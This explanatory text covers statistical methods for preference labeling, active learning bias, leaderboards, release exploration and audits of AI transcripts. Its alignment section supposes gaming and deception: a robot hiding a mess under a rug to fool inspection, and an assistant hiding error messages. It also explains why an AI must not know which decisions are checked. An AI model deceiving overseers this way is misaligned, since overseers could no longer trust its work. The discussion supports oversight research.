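High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 84 and 4 others right, and model B gets those 84 and 8 others right. On the 16 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, because it grades against its own answers. It gives A 96 points and B 92, although the true scores are 88 and 92.

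Agreement between model and human labels can also be quite low. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 label comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and its labels matched the human votes 68 percent of the time. If we set ties aside and assume the errors are balanced, unlimited labels of this quality would add only as much precision as about 16 percent more human votes. The paper trains a classifier to predict which comparisons GPT-5.2 and the voter will agree on.

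### Choosing the most informative pairs

A random sample is good for measurement, but many of its pairs teach a reward model very little. As described earlier, a choice gives the most information about a score gap when either answer could win. To learn how much people value some feature, such as brevity, the answers must also differ in that feature:

information = p(1 − p) × d²

Here p is the chance that the first answer wins and d is how much the two answers differ in the feature. Suppose each unit of brevity adds 1 to the score. A pair that differs by 0.1 is nearly a coin toss but gives only 0.002 units of information. A difference of 2.4 gives the maximum, 0.44, even though the shorter answer wins 92 percent of the time. At a difference of 6, the result is almost certain and the information falls to 0.09.

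In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) extend this to many features, taken from the last layer of the reward model. Their method selects the batch of pairs with the largest determinant of the information matrix, a rule called D-optimal design. They compared eight selection rules across three language models and two Anthropic datasets. For a given number of labels, the D-optimal rule and a version that also accounts for earlier labels produced the reward models that ranked answers best, and their results varied less between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped.

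In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) instead change which answers the policy generates for comparison. Half the time, both answers come from the current policy. Otherwise, one comes from a version that exaggerates the changes training has made to the reference model, and the other from a version that partly undoes them. The team proved that, to a first approximation, this makes DPO's training steps point in the direction that most increases the true reward minus the KL penalty.

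They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, starting each run from the same partly trained policy:

| How the pairs arise | Reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight answers | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

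PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40 percent less training, and Feng and colleagues report savings of over 40 percent in annotation and computing costs. But each PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate as an ordinary pair. With 40 percent fewer pairs, the computation used to generate answers would fall by only about 10 percent, so the main saving is in labels.

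In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for answers on which the policy and the reward model disagree. For each prompt, they sample eight answers and put the reward scores and the policy's log-probabilities on the same scale. A large gap means the reward model gives a high score to an answer the policy would rarely write, or a low score to one it would often write. They send prompts with large gaps to a labeler and use the new labels to improve the reward model before training the policy with it.

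In their safety test, where a lower score is safer, a policy trained without extra labels scored 3.92. Adding labels for randomly chosen answers lowered the score to −0.64, and adding the same number for high-conflict answers instead lowered it to −2.90. On helpfulness, where higher is better, the scores in the same order were −2.32, 1.03 and 3.36.

These figures are for the strictest definition of conflict, which selects the fewest answers. Results improved at stricter settings both for conflict-aware selection and for random selections of the same size, so something other than the choice of answers must have contributed to the trend. Liu and colleagues take the trend as evidence that extreme conflicts are especially useful. The comparison between the two methods at the same setting is more convincing, and conflict-aware selection did better than random selection at every setting in both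 tests.

This method can miss mistakes that the policy and the reward model share. If the policy gives a confident but false answer and the reward model scores it highly, there is no conflict and nobody checks the answer. A random audit would include such answers in proportion to how often they occur.

Models supplied the new labels in all three experiments. PILAF's simulated labeler followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but real annotators often judge close pairs inconsistently, so the savings with people could be smaller. The theory is also still developing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives what is, to its authors' knowledge, the first guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of the problem.

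### The bias this choice creates

Choosing items to label because they are informative also produces selective labels. Suppose a reward model predicts people's choices correctly on 95 percent of 900 easy pairs and 55 percent of 100 hard ones, so its accuracy on all 1,000 pairs is 91 percent. An active learning rule makes each hard pair nine times as likely to be labeled as each easy one. Half the labeled pairs are hard, so accuracy measured on them is 75 percent.

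This bias is easy to correct because the team knows the sampling probabilities. Easy pairs make up 90 percent of the pool but 50 percent of the labels, so each easy label gets a weight of 1.8 and each hard label gets a weight of 0.2. The weighted accuracy is 91 percent again.

In practice, the probabilities change after each label, and the team doesn't label the same item twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. If the team labels M of N items and its m-th choice had probability q at that moment, the weight is

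1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Suppose a team labels 10 of 100 items. If every remaining item is equally likely to be picked at each draw, every weight is 1. If the first item picked had a 5 percent chance of selection on that draw, rather than the equal chance of 1 percent, its weight is 0.27. If it had a 0.5 percent chance, its weight is 1.9.

The weighted average is unbiased only if every remaining item always has some chance of selection. An item that can never be chosen counts as if the model made no error on it. If the rule above excluded easy pairs completely, the weighted error rate would be 4.5 percent instead of 9. Many active learning methods have this problem because they pick only the items with the highest scores. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into selection probabilities, or sometimes choosing an item uniformly at random.

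Correcting the bias doesn't always make a better model. In their experiments, the weights improved linear regression but left neural networks the same or slightly worse. They explain this by two biases that partly cancel, since hard examples make the average loss look too high and overfitting makes the training loss look too low. Their networks had only about 80,000 parameters and classified small images, so the result may not carry over to reward models. They recommend using the weights when testing a finished model, because overfitting to the test labels is not an issue there.

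Leaderboards have the same problem when they choose which models to compare based on earlier votes. If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, the platform could fit the scores by maximum likelihood without accounting for how it chose the pairs. When the formula is only approximate, pairs that appear often have more influence on the scores, so two ways of choosing pairs can produce different rankings even with unlimited votes.

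*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with inverse propensity weights. It then adds a judge model's labels, weighted separately for each pair of models so that the method relies less on the judge where its labels are less useful. More precision is badly needed, since the top model on Arena's math leaderboard in October 2026 could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

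A good judge also lets the platform make fewer comparisons that are expensive or disliked by users. In simulations, this cut costs by up to 53 percent without reducing precision. But the platform can't stop these comparisons completely. Sargent and colleagues proved that, however good the judge is, no well-behaved estimate of a pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual speed if the chance of comparing that pair falls to zero and people's choices are partly unpredictable.

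### Releasing answers that look bad

When only one action produces feedback, a team may have to take that action occasionally just to learn from it. David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long introduced the apple tasting problem in 1992 to study this trade-off.

Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 bad drafts a year. It also mistakenly blocks every draft of one harmless kind, and the team will fix this once one of those drafts is released and works well. If the filter releases each blocked draft with probability ε, users see about 10,000 × ε bad drafts a year, and the filter blocks about 1/ε harmless drafts before releasing one. The sum of these two numbers is smallest when ε is 1 percent, which makes each of them 100. If releasing a bad draft does 100 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the best ε is only 0.1 percent. Users then see about 10 bad drafts a year, but the filter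 blocks about 1,000 harmless drafts before the team discovers the mistake.

This kind of exploration is most valuable early on, because the team can use what it learns for longer. In the lending model described earlier, Wei found that the best rule starts out lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Wei also cites a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that a rule learned from another decision-maker's records may never become optimal if that decision-maker always rejected certain applicants. The best rule can be learned if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

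For some failures, no release rate is acceptable. A company should not send out instructions for a weapon to test whether its filter was right to block them. It can instead draw blocked answers at random and have experts read them privately, which takes time but puts no users at risk. Suppose 30 percent of the blocked answers are harmful. Releasing a random 100 would expose users to about 30 harmful answers. Experts could estimate the harmful rate by reading those 100 privately, with the same standard error of about 5 percentage points.

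Experts cannot tell from reading advice whether it would have helped a particular user. The team can measure this by releasing advice at random, and can limit those releases to low-risk topics or to users who have agreed to take part, though the results may not apply to other topics or users.

### Early proposals in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers proposed random checks of this kind before RLHF became common. In blog posts from around 2015 and 2016, Paul Christiano described counterfactual oversight, in which a person carefully evaluates a small, random share of an AI system's decisions. The system learns to choose the action that would get the best evaluation if someone checked it, and it should treat every decision as if it might be checked.

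An advantage of random audits over a fixed training set is that the evaluations come from situations the system actually faces, and they keep coming as those situations change. The system must not be able to tell which decisions people will check, which a team can ensure by selecting them at random after the system has acted. If people checked only certain topics or times of day, a policy could learn to behave well only in those cases.

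Christiano's 2016 post *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning* turned the idea into a training problem. The system sees its reward in only some episodes but aims to earn a high reward in all of them. The goal is much the same in the theory of monitored decision processes, described earlier.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, including Christiano, discussed this under the name "scalable oversight". The paper suggested starting with simple control tasks in which the system is shown its reward in a random 10 percent of episodes, to test whether it could learn almost as fast as with full feedback. The system could train a model to predict the missing rewards, or select the episodes whose rewards would be most informative. These ideas resemble today's reward models and active learning.

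The paper also argued that rare but thorough evaluations could discourage deception. Suppose a cleaning robot gets feedback every day from its owner's reaction and an occasional reward from a full inspection. If it hides a mess under the rug, the owner's reaction no longer helps it predict the inspection result, so the robot has a reason to keep that reaction reliable. This argument depends on the inspector looking under the rug. If the inspector sees only what the owner sees, the robot gets a high reward from both for hiding the mess, as in the earlier example of an assistant that hides error messages.

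### Rare failures, scarce experts and mistaken auditors

Random audits are inefficient for very rare failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one transcript in a million has a certain problem, reviewers would have to read 3 million without finding it. At five minutes each, this would take 250,000 hours.

A team can get a more precise estimate than a simple lottery gives by sampling suspicious transcripts more heavily, with known probabilities. Suppose an automatic check marks 9,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts as slightly suspicious, and these contain 180 of the 198 missed problems. If reviewers read 1,000 transcripts from this group and 1,000 from the other 90,000, the standard error of the estimated number of missed problems is about 55, compared with 98 for a simple lottery of 2,000. The estimate remains unbiased even if the automatic check is useless, although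 it may then be less precise than one from a simple lottery.

But if a problem occurs only a few times in the 90,000, reviewers will probably see none of those cases. The team then has to look for it in other ways, such as writing prompts designed to cause it. These tests can show that the problem is possible, but not how often it happens in normal use.

Expert time is often the tightest constraint. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared language models with expert judgment on executive decisions, notes that adding newer models gets harder as the experts who judged the earlier ones become unavailable. A different group of experts might also give different scores.

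A team can save expert time by sampling at random a second time. In the original audit, less specialized reviewers could read all 2,000 transcripts and mark 50 as doubtful. Experts would then read those 50 and a random 200 of the other 1,950. They would read 250 transcripts instead of 2,000, but each problem they found among the 200 would add about 483 to the estimated number of missed problems.

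Auditors can also miss problems in the transcripts they read. Problems may be harder to spot in unflagged transcripts, which come without a complaint that can show a reviewer where to look. Suppose reviewers recognize every problem in the flagged transcripts but only a quarter of those in the audit sample. The 4 problems they found then represent 16, the number of missed problems rises from 198 to 792, and the true detection rate is 34 percent instead of 67.

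False alarms also matter when real problems are rare. If reviewers wrongly report a problem in one good transcript per thousand, about 2 of the 4 reported problems would be mistakes. There would then be about 99 missed problems and a detection rate of 80 percent. A second person can check every reported problem with little work here because there are only four.

To estimate how much reviewers miss, the team can secretly add transcripts with known problems to the sample. If reviewers find 30 of 40 planted problems, the team can estimate the total number of real problems in the sample by dividing the number found by 0.75. The estimate is accurate only if the planted problems are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers who catch every planted arithmetic mistake may still accept a well-argued false answer, and the team cannot plant a kind of problem that it doesn't know about.
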